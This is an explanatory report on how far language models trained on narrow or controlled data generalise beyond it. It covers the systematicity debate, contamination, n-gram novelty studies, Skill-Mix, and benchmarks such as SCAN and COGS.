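# Out-of-distribution generalisation and recombination in language models trained on narrow data

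## What counts as going beyond the training data?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is success on cases that the process behind a model's training data would never, or almost never, have produced. It matters for language models because a model must produce something its training text did not contain to help with an unsolved problem. Researchers disagree about how far models can do this, and about whether they succeed by rearranging pieces of the training text or by using a rule that holds beyond it. The clearest evidence comes from models trained on narrow data, which researchers deliberately limit by domain, date, filtering or synthetic design so that they know what is missing.

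### How a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Training uses real text to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error at each position is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the true next token. A p of 0.25 gives an error of 1.39, a p of 0.5 gives 0.69 and a p of 1 gives 0. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of this process. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, introduces it in plain terms.

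A language model writes by picking a token according to the probabilities it has computed, adding it to the text and repeating. Every token has a probability above zero, so in principle the model can produce any string. Producing new text is therefore only hard when the text must also be correct or useful.

Later training stages reshape the pretrained model. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, described these stages for a family of models whose training data anyone can inspect. The developers pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on a further 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents. Next they used fine-tuning, which is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller dataset, here of prompts with good answers. Many of those answers included a chain of thought, the intermediate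 reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. The developers also trained on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training adjusts it towards those that earn a reward, for instance because a program has checked the result. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the total from fine-tuning onwards at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining text.

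Information can also reach a model through the prompt. Worked examples placed above a question can change the model's answer without changing its weights. A fair test therefore has to track both the training data and the prompt, because the prompt may supply something the training data lacks.

The training distribution is the range of possible inputs and outputs, with their frequencies, from which the training examples are drawn. Nobody can write this distribution down for web text, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that the line between in and out of distribution has become blurry for models trained on such broad data. The line is easy to draw for a model trained on a small artificial language.

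### Four kinds of novelty

Suppose a model trains only on lines that each name a coloured shape and give its code, such as "red circle: KW". Each colour and each shape has its own letter, but no line states this. Four colours and four shapes make 16 pairs. The training text contains 12 of them, and the other four are held out for testing.

| | circle | square | triangle | star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
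| red | KW | KX | KY | held out |
| blue | LW | LX | held out | LZ |
| green | MW | held out | MY | MZ |
| yellow | held out | NX | NY | NZ |

Some lines name two shapes in a row, as in "red circle, blue square: KWLX". The 12 permitted pairs allow 144 such lines, and 100 of them, chosen at random, appear in the training text. The other 44 are new to the model, but they are in distribution because the same random draw could have selected them. A correct answer on one of these shows that the model has not merely memorised whole lines.

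"Red star" is a new combination of known parts. The process that wrote the training text never produces it, although each word occurs there with three other partners. Answering KZ requires recombination, which means putting parts that occurred in training together in an arrangement that did not. Handling such cases correctly is called compositional generalisation. The 12 training pairs do not force a network to do this. If every code consists of a colour letter and a shape letter, each of the four held-out pairs has 16 possible codes, so the table has 16⁴ = 65,536 possible completions. All of them fit the training data perfectly, but only one follows the regular pattern. Experiments are needed to find out whether a network produces that one.

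A model extrapolates when it correctly handles values, lengths or depths outside the range seen in training, where depth could be the number of steps in an argument. For example, if every line in training has fewer than five shapes, a line of five tests extrapolation to a greater length, even if each pair of shapes in it is familiar.

"Purple circle" contains a new part, and no reasoner could work out the code unless something fixes the letter for purple. The prompt can supply that letter ("purple square: PX"), which turns the task into recombination, or other training text may determine it indirectly. An instruction to write the code backwards would likewise be a new rule. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) re-examined a 2023 experiment in which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network on puzzles of this sort. Every input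 had its own small dictionary of invented words, which stood for coloured discs or for operations on them. The dictionary changed from puzzle to puzzle, so the meanings of the words were new each time but the type of puzzle was familiar. Training included rules that repeat a disc five times but none that repeat it nine times, because no rule could return more than eight discs. Repeating a disc nine times is therefore new to that network, even if the examples in the input show the rule clearly.

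A test with 12 of the 16 pairs in training can involve different kinds of novelty, depending on which four are held out. If the four red pairs are held out instead, the word "red" never appears in the training data.

Papers also use labels inconsistently. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) follow a common usage in which a new combination counts as in-domain if each single step occurred in training. They also define a stricter boundary called coverage, which includes only inputs that can be reached from training examples by swapping fragments that the data shows to be interchangeable. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) call success on new combinations a strong form of out-of-distribution generalisation. The two papers can therefore give opposite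 labels to much the same test. A broader survey, *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), found six types of generalisation in the literature, including transfer to another language and to another subject area. Its types cut across the four kinds used here. Some recent work, such as *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), keeps the kinds apart by using separate tests for longer cases, shifted inputs and tasks that need an unseen skill.

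### Inside or outside, depending on the description

The phrase "red star" never appears in the training data, but it follows the same pattern as every phrase that does, a colour word followed by a shape word. Whether it counts as new therefore depends on whether we compare whole phrases or patterns.

One task in *Understanding Robust Generalization in Learning Regular Languages* (2022) is to decide whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of zeros. A machine with two states, odd and even, can do this by switching state at every zero. If each string ends after any symbol with probability 0.1, the average length is 10 symbols and about 1.5% of strings are longer than 40. Lowering that probability to 0.05 doubles the average length to 20 and raises the share of strings longer than 40 to about 13%. This changes the distribution of whole strings a lot but hardly changes the distribution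 of single steps (state, symbol, next state). Networks that were also trained to predict the current state coped with such shifts significantly better than networks that learned only the final answer.

Pruthi and colleagues found that the way a test is described can also make it look harder than it is. They trained networks on chains of string functions. One function keeps only the vowels, another returns the most frequent character, and a third sorts the characters. More than one ordering of these three turns "banana" into "a", so a new sequence of functions can have the same effect on the input as a chain seen in training. Models that had learned to give only final answers seemed to handle new chains, but their accuracy fell to near zero once the researchers removed every test chain with an equivalent in training. The group therefore proposes to call a combination unseen only if its overall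 effect is new.

A geometric definition seems to avoid such choices. If each example is represented as a list of numbers, it is a point in a space with one dimension per number. The convex hull of the training points is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. In a plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Under this definition, a model interpolates when a test point falls inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolates when the point falls outside.

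*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows the problem with using the convex hull of the training data to define extrapolation. It cites a theorem about N points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point lands in the hull of the others tends to 1 if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller. At 100 dimensions this threshold is around 11 trillion points. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so the threshold is about 10^459. Intuitively, a point with very many coordinates is almost certain to be extreme in some direction.

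The same happens with real images, even after a trained network has converted them into its own internal features. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Balestriero and colleagues found that 90% of test images fell inside the training hull when they used 10 of the 512 features, 26% when they used 20 and 1% when they used 30. The test photographs come from the same source as the training ones, and networks classify such photographs well. The hull definition counts nearly every test in a high-dimensional space as extrapolation, including routine ones, so it cannot pick out the impressive cases. Balestriero and colleagues concluded that it does not indicate how well a model generalises.

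Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, accepted the mathematics but applied it to a compressed version of the network's last hidden layer. Compressing this layer in small image classifiers from 128 numbers to eight or even four lost almost no accuracy, and most test images then lay inside the convex hull of the training images. With 16 numbers, about half did, so test images inside and outside the hull could be compared. Distance to the nearest training image predicted a correct answer much better than hull membership did. Bonnasse-Gahot takes these results as evidence that such networks do interpolate. The experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs, so they provide little direct evidence about text, but both sides agree that hull membership is the wrong measure.

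The coloured shapes show that whether a held-out pair lies inside the hull of the training data can depend on an arbitrary choice of encoding. If the colours and the shapes are each numbered from 1 to 4 in the order of the table, every pair becomes a point on a grid. Blue triangle and green square then lie inside the hull of the 12 training pairs, while red star and yellow circle are missing corners and lie outside it. If the shapes are renumbered so that square is 1, star 2, circle 3 and triangle 4, all four held-out pairs lie inside. If each of the eight words instead has its own coordinate, 1 if present and 0 if absent, all four lie outside. The task is the same in each case, so a claim that a model went beyond its data has to specify in what respect it did so.

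### The dispute over systematicity

Philosophers argued about cases like "red star" long before language models existed. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn observed that any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. They called this property systematicity and held that thought has it too, so that anyone who can think the first can think the second. Someone who memorises a phrase book lacks it, because they can learn any entry without learning the next. Systematicity follows if sentences have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a noun phrase, a verb and a noun phrase make a sentence, then the same rule produces "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl".

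Fodor and Pylyshyn were criticising connectionism, which tries to explain the mind using networks of simple units with weighted connections, the forerunners of today's models. They granted that one can build a network that handles both sentences, but the same architecture also allows a network that handles only one of them. They argued that a theory of the mind has to explain why minds with such gaps do not occur.

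The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two main replies. David Chalmers objected that the argument would apply to every neural network, including the brain, yet human thought is systematic. Kenneth Aizawa and others pointed out that a symbol-processing program can also have rules for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John", so neither architecture guarantees systematicity without further assumptions. Goodale and Mascarenhas, who think the challenge is still unmet, answer that a symbolic system needs extra complications to handle one sentence but not the other, whereas a network needs extra work to avoid this. They also stress that the challenge is to explain systematicity. A list of the four sentences aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb is perfectly systematic, but it doesn't explain why there are four sentences and not three.

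Experiments on held-out cases cannot settle that question, but they can show whether a particular network, after particular training, filled the gap, and how wide the gap was. The encyclopedia reports Robert Hadley's grading of systematicity, which is useful for describing the width. In the weakest form, a network accepts word sequences it has not seen before. In the strong form, it accepts "Mary loves John" even though "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in training. The equivalent for coloured shapes would be to train on text where "star" occurs only in the second half of two-shape lines, then test the network with "star" in the first half.

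### Contamination

Each of these tests requires knowledge of what the training data contained, which outsiders lack for the leading commercial models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the data as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets and synthetic text. Pruthi and colleagues note that when a model's training data is unknown, a high score may reflect generalisation or the presence of the test cases in that data.

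Contamination is the presence of test material, or of the knowledge it tests, in the training data. Developers look for verbatim copies by string matching, which misses rewordings. The filter for GPT-3, for example, searched for shared runs of 13 words. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked for "semantic duplicates", training items that differ in wording from a test item but teach enough to solve it. The study searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, and used a language model to judge the closest matches. It found duplicates for 76% of the test problems from the programming contest site CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

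Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how duplicates affect scores. Fine-tuning on duplicates of half of a reasoning benchmark called MuSR raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Accuracy on a related benchmark did not improve, but this is a weak comparison because the model scored close to chance on it from the start. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate they estimate for natural data, accuracy on held-out MuSR items still rose by 10 to 11 percentage points. They call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the model does improve on unseen questions, but only on questions of the same kind.

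Their broad definition of contamination includes any training problem that is more general than the test problem or supplies the key insight for solving it. By that standard, a good textbook would contaminate the exam it prepares students for. The line between teaching and contamination again depends on how one describes the test. But contamination causes practical problems even under a narrower definition. Ettinger and colleagues point to reinforcement-learning studies in which spurious rewards worked as well as true ones because the model's earlier training data contained the evaluation. Someone unaware of this overlap would have attributed the results to the wrong cause.

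Narrow data removes much of this doubt. A researcher who writes the generator for the coloured-shape lines can list every pair that is absent from the training data. Filtering a topic out of a larger corpus gives weaker assurance, since hints remain in documents that the filter missed, and later text can leak into a corpus with a cut-off date. However, the more controlled setting is less realistic. Pruthi and colleagues ran most of their tests on a three-layer network trained on only six functions. A large model can also draw on a vast amount of other text when handling a new case, so a failure in the small network does not establish that the large one would fail.

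## How much of what a model writes is new?

The most direct way to look for novelty is to search the training text for what a model has written. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, and the n-novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that never occur in the training corpus. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) illustrates this with letters as tokens. If the corpus contains only "hello" and "world" and a model writes "lloyd", one of the five letters is new (y), as are two of the four pairs, two of the three triples and both four-letter sequences. Longer sequences are more often new because any sequence that contains a new sequence is also new.

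A high share of new sequences means little on its own. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 sequences of ten words, while a corpus of 334 billion tokens contains at most 334 billion sequences of any given length. Most possible sequences are gibberish, but almost any ten-word sequence a person writes will still be missing from the corpus. Researchers therefore compare the model's share with the share in human text that the model did not train on.

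### Counting new word sequences

In 2021, McCoy and colleagues used a method called RAVEN to compare the novelty of model output and human text. According to Merrill and colleagues, the models were small and trained on either less than 1 gigabyte of Wikipedia text or 40 gigabytes of web text. Only 2–3% of the token pairs in the models' output were new, against 6% in human text. But the models combined these mostly familiar pairs into longer sequences that were new more often than those in human text.

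Merrill and colleagues repeated the test on the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a 1,254-gigabyte corpus. Their search tool, Rusty-DAWG, indexes the corpus so that search time does not grow with the corpus. The usual human baseline, text held out from the same corpus, was contaminated because 25% of the held-out documents shared a sequence of 50 tokens with the training data. Merrill and colleagues replaced it with Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection date.

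Merrill and colleagues found the opposite pattern to RAVEN's. In text by the largest Pythia model, with 12 billion weights, 8% of token pairs were new, against 5% in the human text. But 93% of its ten-token sequences were new, against 98% for humans. The researchers suggest that their larger models and corpus may explain the difference. Much of the copied material was boilerplate, such as a 64-token passage from a software licence, which a good predictor should reproduce because it occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile.

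The share of new sequences also depends on temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable tokens when lowered. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model's share of new ten-token sequences fell from 93% to 71%. A sequence can also be new because it is nonsense. Merrill and colleagues point out that the word "n-gram" four times in a row would count as new. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), which tests Pythia and OLMo, another model family with open training data, addresses this by taking the harmonic mean of originality and quality. An output with an originality of 1 and a quality of 0.1 scores 0.18.

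Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, asked how much of a text could be pieced together from snippets found on the web. For each minimum length L, they computed the share of the text's words that are not part of any matching snippet of at least L words. Their Creativity Index sums these shares over a range of lengths. Professional human writing scored 52% higher than model output for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches. Asking ChatGPT to be bold and creative made no significant difference.

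When close paraphrases also counted as matches, the gap for novels grew to 102%, so some of the models' text without exact matches still paraphrased existing text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, lowered the models' scores by 30% when only exact matches counted and by 9% when paraphrases counted too. This training seems to have narrowed the models' phrasing more than their content.

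However, the index is sensitive to style. *The Hunger Games* scored 35% higher than *Twilight*, a bigger gap than the one between human and machine poems. Lu and colleagues also took the human texts from accomplished authors, and their web corpus only approximates the data commercial models trained on.

More recent work relies even less on exact wording to judge novelty. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) examines whether the information in an output appears anywhere in the pretraining corpus, even as a paraphrase. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) has annotators judge which expressions are creative, and treats n-gram novelty only as a possible predictor of their judgement.

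### New sentences in old plots

A sentence that never appears in the training data can still follow a template that does. If a corpus contains hundreds of stories in which a child loses a toy and a friend finds it, a model can use a different child, toy and friend, and nearly every long n-gram will be new. Eldan and Li (2023) studied this problem in *TinyStories*, using a corpus they had built. They wanted to know how small a model could be and still write coherent English, so they limited the corpus to words that a three- or four-year-old understands.

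TinyStories is a corpus of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Such models repeat themselves when simply asked for children's stories, so each prompt included a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn at random from about 1,500 basic words. Some prompts also specified features such as dialogue or a bad ending. A prompt with "decorate", "thunder", "ancient" and a bad ending produced a story about a girl whose roof falls on her decorations during a storm. Models with around 30 million weights learned to write fluent stories from this corpus. GPT-4 graded their writing above that of GPT-2 Large, a general model with 774 million weights, on grammar, creativity and consistency.

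Eldan and Li distinguish three levels of memorisation. A model may copy a story, copy it with the names changed, or keep the general plot and change the details. To test for the first two, they cut 100 training stories after roughly the first 40% and had the models finish them. Most of the endings shared little wording with the originals, and most of their four- and five-token sequences did not occur in the corpus. This is good evidence against copying, but it is less impressive than the same figure would be for the Pile, because a small corpus contains fewer sequences to match. The study also has no baseline of new human-written text.

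They call the third level almost impossible to quantify, and one of their examples shows why. In the story they cut short for the model to finish, a boy annoys a girl by pointing a noisy toy laser at her doll. The training story closest to the model's ending shared only 29% of its word pairs, yet it is also about a boy who annoys a girl who has a doll, by blowing a horn. Low word overlap therefore cannot rule out a borrowed plot.

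Eldan and Li also ran a small test of recombination. In a second version of the corpus, each story is preceded by instructions such as a plot summary or a list of words to include. They removed every case that combined a summary with a word list, trained a model with 33 million weights on the rest, and then gave it a prompt containing both. They report that it could follow the two together. In the story they print, all three required words appear and a bus befriends a shiny car, as in the summary. But the story leaves out another part of the summary, in which the bus has an operation to go faster.

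### From strings to skills

If new wording proves little, one can look for new combinations of skills instead. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, assume that understanding any short text requires a handful of skills, drawn at random from a long list. In one of their examples, councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence". A reader needs to know something about councils and protests to see who "they" are. A model that gives the two groups equal probability makes an avoidable error of log 2, or about 0.69, on a question that every human reader can answer.

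The theory connects such errors to scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the measured error of models of many sizes. One of them gives the average error per token as

1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.61 stands for the unpredictability of language itself, which no model can remove. The other two terms are avoidable error, and they shrink by roughly half when N and D both grow tenfold. Arora and Goyal assume that mistakes of understanding shrink at the same rate.

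"A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models" proves that competence on combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence on single skills. Intuitively, a task that joins two texts gives a model twice as many chances to make a mistake, but a model ten times larger makes half as many mistakes. The larger model should therefore combine twice as many skills about as well as the smaller model combined the original number. Since there are far more possible combinations than texts in any corpus, a model that can handle even a tenth of them must handle some that it never saw in training.

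This conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the theory assumes that skills mix at random and that test texts come from the same random process as training texts. An unseen set of skills is therefore like one of the 44 lines of two coloured shapes that the random draw happened to miss, not like "red star", which the process never produces. The theory predicts success on new cases within the training distribution.

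Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested the idea in *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 skills that have a Wikipedia entry or listing, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and beekeeping. A model receives k random skills and one topic, and must write about the topic in at most k − 1 sentences that show all the skills. One request combined duelling with metaphor, everyday physics, a statistical syllogism (an argument from what is true of most cases) and self-serving bias. GPT-4 answered as a duellist who calls the fight a dance with steel and is as sure he will win as he is that an object will fall. He reasons that he must be nimble because most famous duellists are, and would blame any defeat on uneven ground.

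GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of requests with two skills, 52% with four and 29% with six. Llama 2 70B, a strong open model of the time, fell from 28% with two skills to 2% with three. GPT-4 graded both models' answers, and only the best of three attempts counted. In a small trial, five human graders differed from one another about as much as their average differed from GPT-4.

### Does a rare combination have to be new?

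The case that such texts go beyond the training data begins with a count. From 1,000 skills one can choose five in (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996)/120 ways, which is about 8.25 trillion. With 100 topics, that makes 825 trillion possible requests. Olmo 3's pretraining text had up to 5.9 trillion tokens, so even if a fresh example began at every token, it would cover less than 1% of them. (A passage that showed ten skills would cover 252 sets of five, so the argument also needs such passages to be rare.)

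The actual test used only 101 skills, however. These form about 79 million sets of five, or 7.9 billion requests once topics are included, and a large corpus has many more tokens than that. Yu and colleagues therefore had to estimate how often the skills occur in text. They dropped the 17 most common ones and put the average frequency of the rest at no more than 1.44%, the average frequency of a topic at no more than 0.22%, and the size of the corpus at no more than 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently of one another, the expected number of passages matching a given five-skill request is at most

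0.0144^5 × 0.0022 × 50 billion ≈ 0.07

So at most about 7% of the requests have a match in the corpus. For six skills the figure is 0.1%.

When common skills were excluded and naming a skill outright earned no credit, GPT-4 got full marks on 12% of five-skill requests and 8% of six-skill requests. Even if it succeeded on every request whose combination of skills appeared in the corpus, 5 of the 12 percentage points for five skills and nearly all of the 8 for six skills would come from new combinations.

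The five-skill result is fragile, because the 7% grows with the corpus. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, put it at 11% for 2 trillion tokens, and GPT-4 may have trained on more than that. The six-skill result would still hold for a corpus dozens of times larger, but it is based on only a handful of successes. Yu and colleagues drew 100 six-skill requests, of which only about a third can be expected to contain no common skill.

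Both results also depend on independence, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs of skills. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis*, describe complex combinations as long-tailed, meaning a few are common and most are rare. The average is then a poor guide to any particular combination, although one picked at random will usually be rare.

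Even if the combinations are new, they may be easy. A writer can often deal with skills one at a time, putting a metaphor in one clause and a red herring in the next without having to change the metaphor. Yu and colleagues also removed skills that combine badly with others, such as situational irony. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 could combine skills chosen for their compatibility, but it provides less evidence about cases where one skill changes how another works.

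### Few skills in training, more in the test

Learning individual skills does not automatically enable a model to combine them, though. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on texts that each showed a single skill. The model then managed single literary and rhetorical skills 87% of the time, but pairs only 15% of the time. If success at each skill were independent, it would have managed pairs about 76% of the time (0.87 × 0.87). Part of the shortfall comes from the length limit, which allows only one sentence whether the model has to show one skill or two.

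They then tested whether training on examples of combined skills would help. GPT-4 wrote 13,957 training texts, each using one, two or three skills. The texts with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical skills. The other 48 skills, which included logic, common sense and reasoning about other minds, appeared only in single-skill texts, so the fine-tuning data contained no combinations of them. The table gives the share of requests with full marks on these 48 skills, using topics that were also held out.

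| Model and fine-tuning texts | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, none | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| one skill each | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| one or two skills | 75% | 25% | 5% | 2% |
| one to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| Mistral 7B, none | 48% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| one skill each | 64% | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| one or two skills | 85% | 37% | 17% | 10% |
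| one to three skills | 86% | 49% | 26% | 13% |

Training the models to combine some skills helped them combine others and, to a lesser degree, combine more skills than any fine-tuning text contained. In this report's terms, the first gain is recombination and the second is extrapolation, both relative to the fine-tuning data. The amount of data does not explain the gains. In a separate comparison across all the skills, fine-tuning on 8,000 texts, some of which combined three skills, raised Llama's four-skill score to 11%, while fine-tuning on about 10,000 texts with one or two skills left it at 1%. GPT-4's bias towards its own style does not explain the gains either, since the improvements were also large when Claude 3 Opus did the grading.

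Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. But Llama 2 and Mistral had already been pretrained on undisclosed text, which may well include passages that combine logic and common sense. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples may have taught the models to combine skills, or how to apply an ability they already had to this unusual task. On tests with five uncommon skills, both models scored 2–3% on the held-out skills, far below the 11% threshold that Zhao and colleagues applied. After training on about 1,000 additional texts with four skills, the models scored 16% and 23% on the literary and rhetorical skills they had practised combining, but only 5% and 2% on the held-out ones.

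Success at Skill-Mix is also hard to judge exactly. Claude 3 Opus gave the fine-tuned Llama full marks on 57% of three-skill requests, while GPT-4 gave it full marks on 33%, and there is no answer key to show which grader was right. Success is easier to judge on a held-out pair such as "red star", which has exactly one correct code.

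## Can a model trained from scratch recombine parts it has seen?

Researchers have built larger versions of the "red star" test, in which every item has one right answer and the training data is fully known. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced one of the best known, called SCAN. A network has to translate commands in simplified English into sequences of actions. The 13 words of the language form 20,910 commands, such as these:

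| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump | JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| turn left twice | LTURN LTURN |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left and walk thrice | LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

### Four ways to hold out commands

Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of a recurrent network from scratch on SCAN alone. A recurrent network reads a command one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. The best accuracy depended heavily on which commands they held out of training.

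| Held-out commands | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| a random 20% | 99.8% |
| all that need 24 or more actions (training stops at 22) | 20.8% |
| all that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| all that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

The random test is in distribution, like the 44 unseen lines of coloured shapes. Networks did well on it even with little data. A network trained on only 4% of the commands got about 93% of the others right.

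In both of the last two tests, the network often saw the bare command ("turn left" or "jump") and saw other verbs in every kind of combination. But the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to commands such as "walk left", so the network had seen how it fits among other actions, while JUMP occurred only by itself. Lake and Baroni compared the network's internal representations of commands, using a measure on which 1 means that two point in the same direction. The closest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the closest to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15, so the network had not learned that "jump" is a verb like the others.

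Even with "turn left", where the network succeeded, it did not seem to follow a rule. In one typical run it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. It could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", which a person who understood the first command would not get wrong.

### English sentences and database questions

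SCAN covers very little of English. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) asks networks to translate more varied sentences into formulas that state who did what. "A cat smiled" becomes cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁), meaning there is a cat and it does the smiling. The 24,155 training examples leave 21 deliberate gaps. Most concern single words. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, but is the object in the test sentence "The baby liked the hedgehog". Three concern sentence structure, such as test sentences that nest clauses or phrases three to twelve deep when training sentences nest them at most two deep.

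Small networks scored 96–99% on ordinary new sentences but only 16–35% on the gaps. Accuracy on the gaps had a standard deviation of 6–8 percentage points across runs that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the examples. As with the 65,536 possible completions of the coloured-shape table, the training data did not determine which pattern a network would adopt.

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) introduced CFQ, a benchmark in which a network translates English questions into queries for the Freebase database. Its training and test sets contain single parts at similar frequencies, but vary in how much the frequencies of combinations differ, which the paper calls "compound divergence". Accuracy fell as this divergence rose, and the divergence accounted for 81–88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11–22% for differences in length. A follow-up,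 *-CFQ* (2020), found that more training data kept reducing errors, but new combinations remained difficult at every training set size tested.

These scores are of historical interest, since they come from small networks from 2017 to 2020. Some researchers responded by redesigning the network. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes an architecture that did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. Lake and Baroni later changed the training instead.

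### Practice on changing grammars

Meta-learning trains a network on many small learning problems so that it becomes better at solving new ones. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, applied it to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, in which each position in a text can draw directly on the others. Theirs had only 1.4 million weights. Training consisted of 100,000 puzzles with invented words, the kind that Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined. Each puzzle, or episode, went as follows:

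1. A program draws up a random grammar. Four invented words each stand for a coloured circle, and three others stand for operations on the circles around them.
2. The program uses this grammar to write 14 worked examples and 10 queries.
3. The network receives the worked examples together with a query and writes a row of circles.
4. Training adjusts the weights towards the target answer, and the next episode has a different grammar.

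After training, the weights stay fixed and the network is tested on a new grammar. Suppose that "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. The worked examples show that "blicket" puts the circle named before it on both sides of the circle named after it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. They also show that "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red. The right answer to "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is then blue, green, red, green.

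Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of problem to 25 people, who were exactly right 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the network. On queries whose answers were longer than any in the worked examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. The scores are close partly by design, because for some queries the training target was a typical human mistake, such as turning every word into exactly one circle, and these mistakes appeared at about the rate seen in people. More tellingly, the best of ten training runs produced a network whose most probable answer was right on every query.

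The method also worked on parts of the older benchmarks, for which Lake and Baroni created episodes by shuffling the meanings of words. The error rate fell to 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" test and to 0.87% on the 18 COGS gaps that concern single words. But the network got everything wrong on SCAN's longer sequences and on the three structural gaps in COGS.

### Did the training supply the answer?

Goodale and Mascarenhas object that the network was tested on the same task and class of grammars it was trained on. Lake and Baroni held out the test grammar, but its words and operations all came from the range covered in training.

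Every operation in training returned between two and eight circles, and the network failed outside that range. It could not apply a word that repeats a circle nine times or one that returns a single circle unchanged. It could not even copy the answer when the worked examples included the same query and its solution. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained a new network without any operation that returns four circles, and it could not reliably apply such an operation either.

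They found failures inside the range too. They wrote 100 random queries for the test grammar and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 queries right under every assignment and 25 right under none. One query, with English words in place of the invented ones, is "red surround blue after blue thrice" (three blues, then red, blue, red), where the worked examples show blue only by itself. The network answered it correctly with 46% of the assignments, or 64% when the examples were shuffled. In the unshuffled version it scored 62% when the colour shown only by itself was green and 16% when it was yellow, although the choice of colour should make no difference. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) also cites unsystematic errors as evidence against the claim of human-like generalisation. Nobody has yet tested people on these new queries, though Goodale and Mascarenhas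 strongly suspect that people would manage them.

Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, defend the method. Ordinary training never directly rewards a network for handling new combinations, so they think the failures of networks trained this way led researchers to underestimate what networks can learn. On this view, the method's purpose is to supply the missing practice. Children may get similar practice when they learn a word and immediately use it in new phrases, and language models may get it from ordinary text when a document introduces a term and then uses it in a new way.

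Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that the human participants solved the puzzles without any such training. They add that GPT-4 scored only 58% on the task despite being trained on a vast amount of text. That figure dates from 2023 and is a poor guide to current models.

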